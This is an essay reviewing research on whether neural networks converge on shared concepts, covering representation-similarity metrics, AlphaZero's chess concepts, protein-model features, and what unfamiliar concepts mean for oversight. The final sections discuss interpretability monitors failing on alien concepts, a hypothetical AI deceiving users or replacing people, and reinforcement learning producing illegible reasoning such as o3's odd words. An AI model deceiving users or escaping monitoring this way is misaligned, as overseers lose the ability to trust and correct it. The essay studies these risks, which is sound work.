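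"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes for this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. A larger network is also more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which should keep large ones from settling on needlessly complicated alternatives.

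They also prove convergence for an idealised world, which consists of a series of separate events. Each source records every event in its own format and never uses the same record for two different events. If a network learns which records occur close together in time, its embeddings can satisfy

⟨f(x_a), f(x_b)⟩ = log [ P(x_a, x_b) / (P(x_a) P(x_b)) ] + c

where the left side is the inner product of two embeddings and c is a constant. The logarithm is pointwise mutual information, the same quantity that shapes word embeddings and CLIP. Recording the events as pixels instead of words doesn't change how often they occur together, so the right side is the same for every source. A picture network and a text network would therefore learn the same inner products.

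Real sources violate these assumptions. Many different scenes fit the caption "my dog asleep on the sofa". Reporting bias also changes how often events appear in text, so a network trained on text will learn different values from one trained on a camera's record of every event.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different sources can contain different information, which they suggest limits how similar two networks can become. In a preliminary test, they found that more detailed captions increased the similarity between networks.

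### Natural abstractions

According to John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, very different learners will arrive at the same concepts that people use. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains that only a small part of the information about a system usually matters far away from it. The pressure of a gas, for instance, depends on a few quantities such as its temperature, not on where each molecule is. Under the hypothesis, people's concepts are summaries of the information that matters far away.

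Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one observer's concept must have a counterpart in another's model. Suppose an observer measures X₁ and X₂ and explains them with an unobserved variable Λ. This variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the measurements contain no further information about each other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
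- **Redundancy.** Each measurement alone determines Λ: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty.

The bias of a loaded die satisfies mediation, because the rolls are independent once you know the bias. It fails redundancy, because one roll doesn't reveal it. The colour of a bicycle satisfies redundancy if every small patch of a photograph shows it, but it may fail mediation, because two patches can also share other things, such as the lighting. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both conditions, at least approximately, because you can measure it in any large enough part of the gas and it accounts for everything that two distant parts have in common.

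Suppose that two observers, Alice and Bob, predict the same measurements, and that each has a variable that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, or it wouldn't fully explain the link between them. If Alice's variable is also redundant, she can work it out from either measurement, so it is part of what X₁ and X₂ have in common, and Bob's variable determines it.

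Redundancy is also the only way for Alice to guarantee this. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so hers must follow from each one alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the same measurements, but networks trained on different sources may not. A language model predicts words and an image network may predict parts of pictures, so they may have no measurements in common. Even when their sources cover the same subject, such as the colour of bananas, they can imply different probabilities. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and it could be so complicated that the two networks arrange the same items quite differently. Some sets of measurements have no natural latent.

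### Counting shared neighbours

To compare an image network with a language model, researchers take n pictures with captions and find each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours for item i, the *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is

score = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

It is 1 if the networks share every neighbour and 0 if they share none. In this invented example, k is 1, the image network relies most on the background, and the language model relies most on the animal.

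| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | Horse on grass | Dog on sofa | No |
| Dog on sofa | Cat on sofa | Dog on grass | No |
| Cat on sofa | Dog on sofa | Dog on sofa | Yes |
| Horse on grass | Dog on grass | Dog on grass | Yes |

The score is 0.5, compared with 0.33 for guessing. But the two matches occur only because the collection has no other cat or horse. If we add a cat on grass and a horse on a sofa, the language model pairs each animal with its own kind, the image network still pairs animals by background, and the score falls to zero.

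Huh and colleagues used 1,024 items and k = 10, so guessing would score about 0.01. The highest score they found between an image network and a language model was 0.16. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the networks.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. They used DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and OpenLlama, a language model with three billion weights.

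| Items in the collection | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but identical representations would agree regardless of the number of items. Two image networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.

The score between text and images stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at one hundredth of the collection's size. With 15 million items, k is 150,000, so the networks agree roughly on what kind of thing a picture shows. The original test used k = 10 with 1,024 items, which is also about one hundredth, so it too tested agreement on broad categories.

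The same applies to the finding that better language models are more similar to image networks. With a million items, Koepke and colleagues found this trend when k was one hundredth of the collection but not when k was 10. They also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. Recent models no longer followed the upward trend when they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, but the trend partly continued when they ranked the models by how well they predicted text.

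Some of the gap may come from the captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a language model's representation of a caption depends partly on the scene and partly on incidental features of that caption. These features would lower the score even if both networks organised scenes in the same way.

Koepke and colleagues' test with longer captions partly addresses this. They had a Gemini model describe photographs in up to 500 words, and found that similarity stopped increasing at 100 to 250 words. Different language models agreed closely with one another on these descriptions, but they all received the same text, so some of that agreement could come from accidents of wording.

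For the same photographs, the two kinds of network agreed more closely on the strongest patterns in their representations than on the representations as a whole. The distances in the two kinds of network correlated at 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest patterns in each, and at 0.55 when they included all the patterns. This is consistent with word embeddings, where the strongest patterns separate broad categories.

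However, text and image networks disagree about more than small details within a category. Within single categories, the correlation between text and image networks was 77 to 85% as high as between two image networks. Across all the photographs, it was only 51 to 58% as high.

### What survives a correction for chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity measures rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks can score higher because two sets of random numbers can look similar by chance when there are many dimensions and few items. Depth can also raise the score, since researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare.

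To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that pictures have the wrong ones, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the calibrated score is

max[ (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

With a threshold of 0.20, for example, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language networks. They used several global measures, which compare the arrangement of all the items at once. For a common one, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), calibration reduced the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

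They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because two networks that arrange items the same way overall would also give each item the same neighbours.

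*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while measures such as CKA are global and depend on distances. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

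After calibration, this score also generally rose with network size. The researchers then gave less credit to a shared neighbour or link if the two networks disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / t)

Here D_A and D_B are the two lengths, after rescaling, and t sets the tolerance. At t = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the credit to 0.39. The average nearest-neighbour score kept 39% of its original value at this setting, and the tree score kept 35%. At t = 0.01, both kept about 6%. A stricter test inevitably lowers the scores, but their rise with network size also faded. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart those items are.

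The spanning tree partly captures local structure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore between nearest neighbours, so it is unsurprising that the tree score and the nearest-neighbour score correlated at 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

All of these critics find that networks agree poorly on exact distances, but they disagree about what agreement remains. Gröger and colleagues believe the networks still agree on local structure, and You and colleagues believe the agreement extends to global structure. Koepke and colleagues argue that the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are not local, so the agreement that survived calibration was about broad categories. You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items, so this objection applies to their work too. It seems to me the strongest point in the dispute, because it comes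 with a direct test on larger collections.

The global trend may not have disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that calibrated CKA still rises with language-model size in the middle and last layers if researchers prepare the data as Huh and colleagues did. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

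Similarity scores alone can't show whether two networks have learned the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why using an old philosophical problem. If both dogs and badly lit horses activate an internal state, we can't tell from the correlation whether the state represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Finding the same state in a second network wouldn't settle the question. The paper recommends studying how each network uses its representations.

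### Molecules, materials and proteins

Pictures and captions are only one pair of sources, and people choose the contents of both. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that take very different descriptions of matter as input. Some take molecules written as strings of letters, some take the positions of atoms, and others take protein sequences or structures. The study also included general-purpose language models.

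For small molecules, models that use strings and models that use atomic positions were more similar to each other than the best pairs of image and language networks. The molecules were all close to their most stable shapes, so a string listing the atoms and bonds was nearly enough to determine the shape. This is close to the one-to-one records assumed in Huh and colleagues' proof. Protein sequence models and structure models were nearly twice as similar to each other as the small-molecule models were, as expected from the traces of coevolution in natural sequences.

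The better a model predicted the energies of materials like those in its training data, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model, Meta's UMA Medium. One exception was MACE-OFF, which was trained on molecules instead of materials. It did well on small molecules, but its representations were unlike those of the other accurate models, so good predictions don't always require the common representation.

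Results on familiar and unfamiliar inputs differed in a revealing way:

| | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar, larger molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate models | Contain different information from one another | Contain nearly the same, incomplete information |
| Models group mainly by | Training data | Architecture |

On familiar materials, the model eSEN was more similar to a model with another architecture trained on the same data than to a version of itself trained on different data. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models' representations left out important chemical features, and they were similar because they left out the same ones. Models can therefore score high on similarity because they miss the same features, so researchers need to check accuracy as well.

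The training sources were also less varied than one might expect from 59 models, because about half of the models had trained on one or more of the same three collections of simulated materials. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current materials models depend too much on their training data to have reached a universal representation.

### A shared world or shared data?

Text and image networks may be similar for a more ordinary reason. People photograph and write about the same things on a human scale, such as cars. Both kinds of network would then learn a category for cars because people care about cars, whether or not every intelligent observer would need one. Both also tend towards simple solutions, which would push them towards similar representations of similar data. If so, networks trained only on quantum simulations or maps of distant galaxies might converge on quite different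 concepts.

The evidence for universal features may also be selective. Researchers readily notice when many image networks learn to detect edges, but they are less likely to report a unit that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which may exist in only one network. Edge detectors are also close to the best mathematical solution for describing small patches of a picture, so agreement on edges is weak evidence of agreement on dogs or trees.

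A deeper objection comes from physics. Even temperature depends on a choice to describe a gas by a few overall quantities and ignore the rest, and theories at different scales don't always fit together. For example, the ray theory of light predicts infinite brightness where rays focus. The wave theory avoids this, but explaining the patterns near the focus takes concepts that aren't part of the simple ray picture. If no single description of reality is enough, there may be no single representation for networks to converge on.

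This argument against convergence is weaker than it first appears, because two networks could both learn the same patchwork. Defenders of natural abstractions can also reply that molecular motion soon erases nearly all information about a gas's past state apart from a few quantities, so any observer who wants to predict the gas's behaviour has to use those quantities.

Huh and colleagues' main reply to the shared-data objection is that networks would still converge if trained on broader data. They argue that very few representations would fit everything in a large enough dataset, such as the whole internet plus all other scientific measurements. Differences between networks trained on narrow collections may just show that the collections are too narrow.

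Critics answer that such a collection would still reflect human choices. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths people can see, microphones cover the range of human hearing, and physicists build particle colliders to look for what their theories predict. Adding more records with the same bias wouldn't correct it, as with the colours of bananas, but adding records from a different source might.

Another problem with the reply is that if every network trains on everything, the networks no longer have different sources. Their agreement would show that a broad mixture of data is enough to produce similar representations, but not that text alone or images alone would produce the same ones.

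### An experiment to separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to change how people select the records while keeping the world the same. They could train one network on pictures taken by automatic cameras at random places and times, and a second network of the same design on the same number of photographs from the web, without giving either network captions. They would then compare both networks with the same language models, using detailed descriptions of new pictures from each collection.

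If the similarity comes from the world, both image networks should become more like the language models as all the networks grow, and the difference between the two should shrink. If it comes from shared human choices, the network trained on web photographs should remain much more like the language models than the other image network is. A third network, trained on radar or sonar records of the same places, would show how much of the similarity depends on cameras that record what human eyes can see.

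The comparison would need large collections, several neighbourhood sizes, a correction for chance, and a baseline from networks that differ only in their random starting weights. A simulated world would allow tighter control, because researchers could choose which events a simulated writer leaves out. They could also change individual representations to test whether both networks use a shared distinction to make predictions.

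Both explanations could be partly right. All three image networks might then agree with the language models on broad categories, such as water, buildings and plants, while only the network trained on web photographs matched the language models' finer distinctions.

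## Do networks trained on non-human data form concepts that people lack?

Games make it easier to tell how much a network's concepts depend on people's choice of records, because a network can learn the same game from records of human play or by playing against itself. In self-play, people supply only the rules.

### Go with and without human games

One network in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves. It then improved by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to a reward, such as a win, become more likely. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

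AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and produces a probability p_a for each move a, plus an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations and arrives at better probabilities, π_a. The program plays by these until the game ends with result z. Training then minimises

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term corrects the network's estimate of the result, the second moves its probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats without using any human moves as targets.

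After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the win to the program's freedom from the limits of human knowledge. But the program also had a better architecture, and two changes to the network each added about 600 Elo points. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

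A better comparison used a second network with the same architecture, trained to predict the moves in human games. It predicted both the moves and the winners of professional games more accurately than the self-play network did. Yet the self-play network was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. But one network learned to imitate people and the other to win, so the gap in strength doesn't measure the effect of the data alone.

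AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what Go players know, including many standard corner sequences, but it came to prefer variations nobody had known. It also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners learn the ladder early, a capturing sequence that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training. Silver and colleagues based these findings on the games it played, which don't show what concepts the network represented.

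### How AlphaZero came to represent human chess concepts

AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess in the same way. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for concepts that chess players use. They wrote 116 of these as small programs, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops, and took others from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They fitted linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many points in training, using about 100,000 positions from human games.

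For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, but much better on the network after about 32,000 of its million training steps. AlphaZero had therefore learned to compute these concepts without seeing any human games.

The researchers also tested which concepts helped explain AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. In one test, they fitted that estimate using only the difference between the two players' counts of each piece. The fitted weights showed how much a knight or a queen affected the estimate relative to a pawn.

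| Training steps | What had changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the pieces each side has) and space began to help explain the estimates |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to matter, then mattered much more |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopted the openings that people commonly play |
| 128,000 | Its piece values were close to those in chess books |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought that the version trained for 32,000 steps beat the one trained for 16,000 mainly through its grasp of material, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

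AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. Nearly all early recorded games start with the same pawn move, and players gradually adopted others, whereas AlphaZero started with all first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its preferences also depended on chance, so data without human influence don't necessarily lead to the same preferences each time. In one well-known position where experts consider two replies about equally good, two training runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and two others gave the other reply between 85% and 90%.

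Researchers can't find non-human concepts by probing a network for human ones. When McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's representations into factors without using labels, they could not explain most of the factors in the later layers.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people might lack. They represented each concept as a vector **v** in one of AlphaZero's layers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rated as worse. If **z**ₜ⁺ is the network's representation after t moves of the chosen line, and **z**ₜ⁻ is the same for a worse line, then **v** has to satisfy

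**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every t

A penalty keeps most entries in **v** at zero. Such a vector represents something that the better line has more of, but this could be as ordinary as an extra pawn, so the researchers filtered the candidate vectors in two ways.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this copy on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped less than training on the concept's positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

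The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in each set of representations. They then calculated

novelty = error using k directions from human games − error using k directions from AlphaZero's games

where the error is how badly the directions rebuild **v**. They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive at every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. This shows that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. It doesn't show that no person has thought of it, because a grandmaster may know an idea and rarely get to play it.

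Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions and received new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
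| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Each round had only about four puzzles per concept, so a few easy ones could make a large difference. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have tested this, but only the experiment with the network student included such a comparison.

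One puzzle shows how such a concept can differ from ordinary chess knowledge. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the king just enough that White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still stand better. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining the two for a long-term advantage in a position like this.

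These concepts were new in the way a new chess opening is new, and people could learn them from a handful of examples. But the teachability filter would have removed any concept that another network couldn't learn quickly, so the study provides little evidence about concepts that are harder to teach.

Human concepts can also be hard to detect in a network trained without self-play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Their best probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with 80 to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers process positions in an alien way. A simpler explanation is that the last layers mainly represent the choice of move and no longer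 need the concepts that earlier layers used to reach it.

### Features without a name in proteins and DNA

In biology, researchers can compare a network's features with thousands of existing labels. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 protein language model, splitting each layer's 320 numbers into 10,420 features. It compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and types of domain (protein sections with their own structure or function).

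A feature counted as a match if its F1 score for a concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the label. Recall is normally the share of labelled positions where the feature is active, but that penalises precise features. One feature was active at just two positions in each of the 45 domains of a certain type. Its ordinary recall was 0.011 because each domain is hundreds of amino acids long. Simon and Zou therefore counted the share of domains where a feature was active, which gave this feature a recall of 1.

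In the best layer, 2,548 features, or about 24% of the layer's features, matched a concept. By comparison, at most 46 of the 320 original numbers in any layer did. When the researchers shuffled the protein model's weights, no features matched the biological concepts, although hundreds still matched single types of amino acid. The biological matches therefore depend on what the model learned from natural sequences.

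Most features still had no match, and Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across layers. There are several possible reasons:

| What an unmatched feature could be | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the labels | A known kind of site that curators haven't marked | Search other databases and the literature |
| A difference in scale | A pattern much narrower or broader than any label | Compare it with more detailed labels |
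| An artefact | A pattern from over-represented species, or from the autoencoder's settings | Retrain on balanced data and with new starting weights |
| A new concept | A shared site whose role nobody knows | Mutate the site and measure what changes |

Some features certainly have no matching label because the labels are incomplete, not because people lack the concept. Simon and Zou found a cluster of features with no Swiss-Prot match that were active on glycosyltransferases, a well-known group of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules.

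To describe each unlabeled feature, the researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about 40 proteins in which the feature was active to different degrees. They tested its descriptions by using them to predict the feature's activity in other proteins. This method works for concepts that existing words can describe. As Schut and colleagues note about chess, any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, so a new concept may need a new term.

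Other groups have had similar results. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also used Claude to annotate the features they found, including some related to protein families and functions. In Lius's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, the biophysicist James Fraser says that it is very hard to work out directly what such features reveal, and that using AI to interpret AI risks "going down a rabbit hole".

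Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for helices and sheets in the proteins that genes encode, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The viral DNA feature was also active on the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. The training sequences weren't labeled with any of these things, but biologists already had names for all of them.

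In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) hope to go further and learn about biology by studying the model. When a feature helps predict a property of a protein but has no known function, they treat it as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism. None of these protein and DNA studies confirmed such a hypothesis in the laboratory. The evidence for new concepts is therefore better in chess, where people at least showed that they could use what they learned.

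*Weird Features in Protein LLMs* gives another reason to study these models. Proteins have a very different underlying structure from language, so studying protein models may expose otherwise unnoticed flaws in tools that researchers have refined on language.

### Why unfamiliar concepts matter for oversight

Many plans for overseeing AI depend on interpreting its concepts. For instance, a researcher might check whether a system is planning to deceive its users by looking for a feature that represents deception. This is easier if the system learned its concepts from human writing, which distinguishes honesty from deception.

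That advantage could shrink. In a 2025 essay, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict an "era of experience", in which AI systems learn mainly by acting in the world rather than from human data. They think such systems may find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and acknowledge that this could make the systems harder to interpret.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces one of the deepest disagreements about AI risk to this question. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis implies that a capable AI will have counterparts to most human concepts. In Wentworth's view, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, basically rejects it. If Yudkowsky is right, three problems follow:

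- **Instructions.** The AI can't faithfully represent what people mean, so it can't reliably do what they ask.
- **Goals.** An AI that cares about "humans" cares about its own version of that concept, and might replace people with something that fits it better or uses fewer resources.
- **Monitoring.** Tools for reading the network find only rough correlations, which break down in new situations.

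Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. A translation between the two sets of concepts probably exists, but it could be so long that developers would have to specify it with extreme precision. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky's view is right. If natural abstractions exist, the three problems become solvable in principle.

Yudkowsky's reply under the post is milder than his earlier statement that AI would be alien "on a staggering scale". He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. This last group includes human values and the concept "easy to understand", because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it.

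Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, answers that an AI that predicts people's behaviour needs good models of people. Human values affect what people do, so the AI should represent them, including the values that people profess but don't live up to. This is a good argument that a capable system will be able to model human concepts, but it doesn't show that the system will use them for its own decisions. As a third commenter points out, an actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone. An AI could likewise have an excellent model of kindness and use it only to predict people.

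To oversee the system, researchers would therefore have to change the concept inside the network and check whether the system's choices change, as Huang and Chang did with their counting network.

### Could better models become harder to read?

Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the internals of neural networks, has conjectured that as models improve, they become easier and then harder for people to understand. In his view, weak models use confused concepts, better ones use concepts people recognise, and the most capable may use increasingly alien ones. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* reproduces Olah's chart of this pattern and argues that the final decline in readability is likely for some concepts but not others.

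The best way for a network to recognize dogs reliably may be to use roughly the features people use. Scientific concepts are different, because scientists keep replacing them with more useful ones. An AI that invented new physics might be as hard to follow as a modern physicist explaining electronics to someone in the year 500. People would also have trouble telling whether any explanations it offered were honest.

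AlphaZero provides a little evidence for Olah's curve. McGrath and colleagues found that as AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict from AlphaZero's representations, then harder. Stockfish's measure of material also became less predictable from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. But both measures are formulas from an old chess engine, so AlphaZero may have stopped representing the formulas while still representing the ideas behind them.

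Methods that don't need human labels could help researchers find concepts that people lack. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* connects Schut and colleagues' work with Collin Burns's argument that such methods should still work on superhuman systems. In chess, however, the researchers could check a concept by testing whether it led to AlphaZero's moves, which they had good reason to trust. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether an AI's plan is in people's interests.

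### Reinforcement learning in language models

This question has practical importance for language models, because developers now train them first on human text and then with reinforcement learning. In a typical mathematics exercise, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing directly encourages the model to keep its reasoning readable.

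In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. When training its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced the model's performance.

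Later in 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model that used ordinary words, such as "watchers" and "marinade", in strange ways. The words may have acquired private meanings during training, or their use may be a meaningless habit that training did not penalize.

This evidence is weak because it covers only the wording of a few models. A model could start writing strangely without much change in how it represents the world, and its representations could drift even if its writing stayed clear. Reinforcement learning can also make models more humanlike, since developers often reward answers that people like.

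A direct test would compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers would measure how well probes for human concepts transfer between the two versions, and whether altering the model's representations of those concepts still changes its answers. They would also need a third version given the same amount of extra training on human text, because any further training alters a network's representations.
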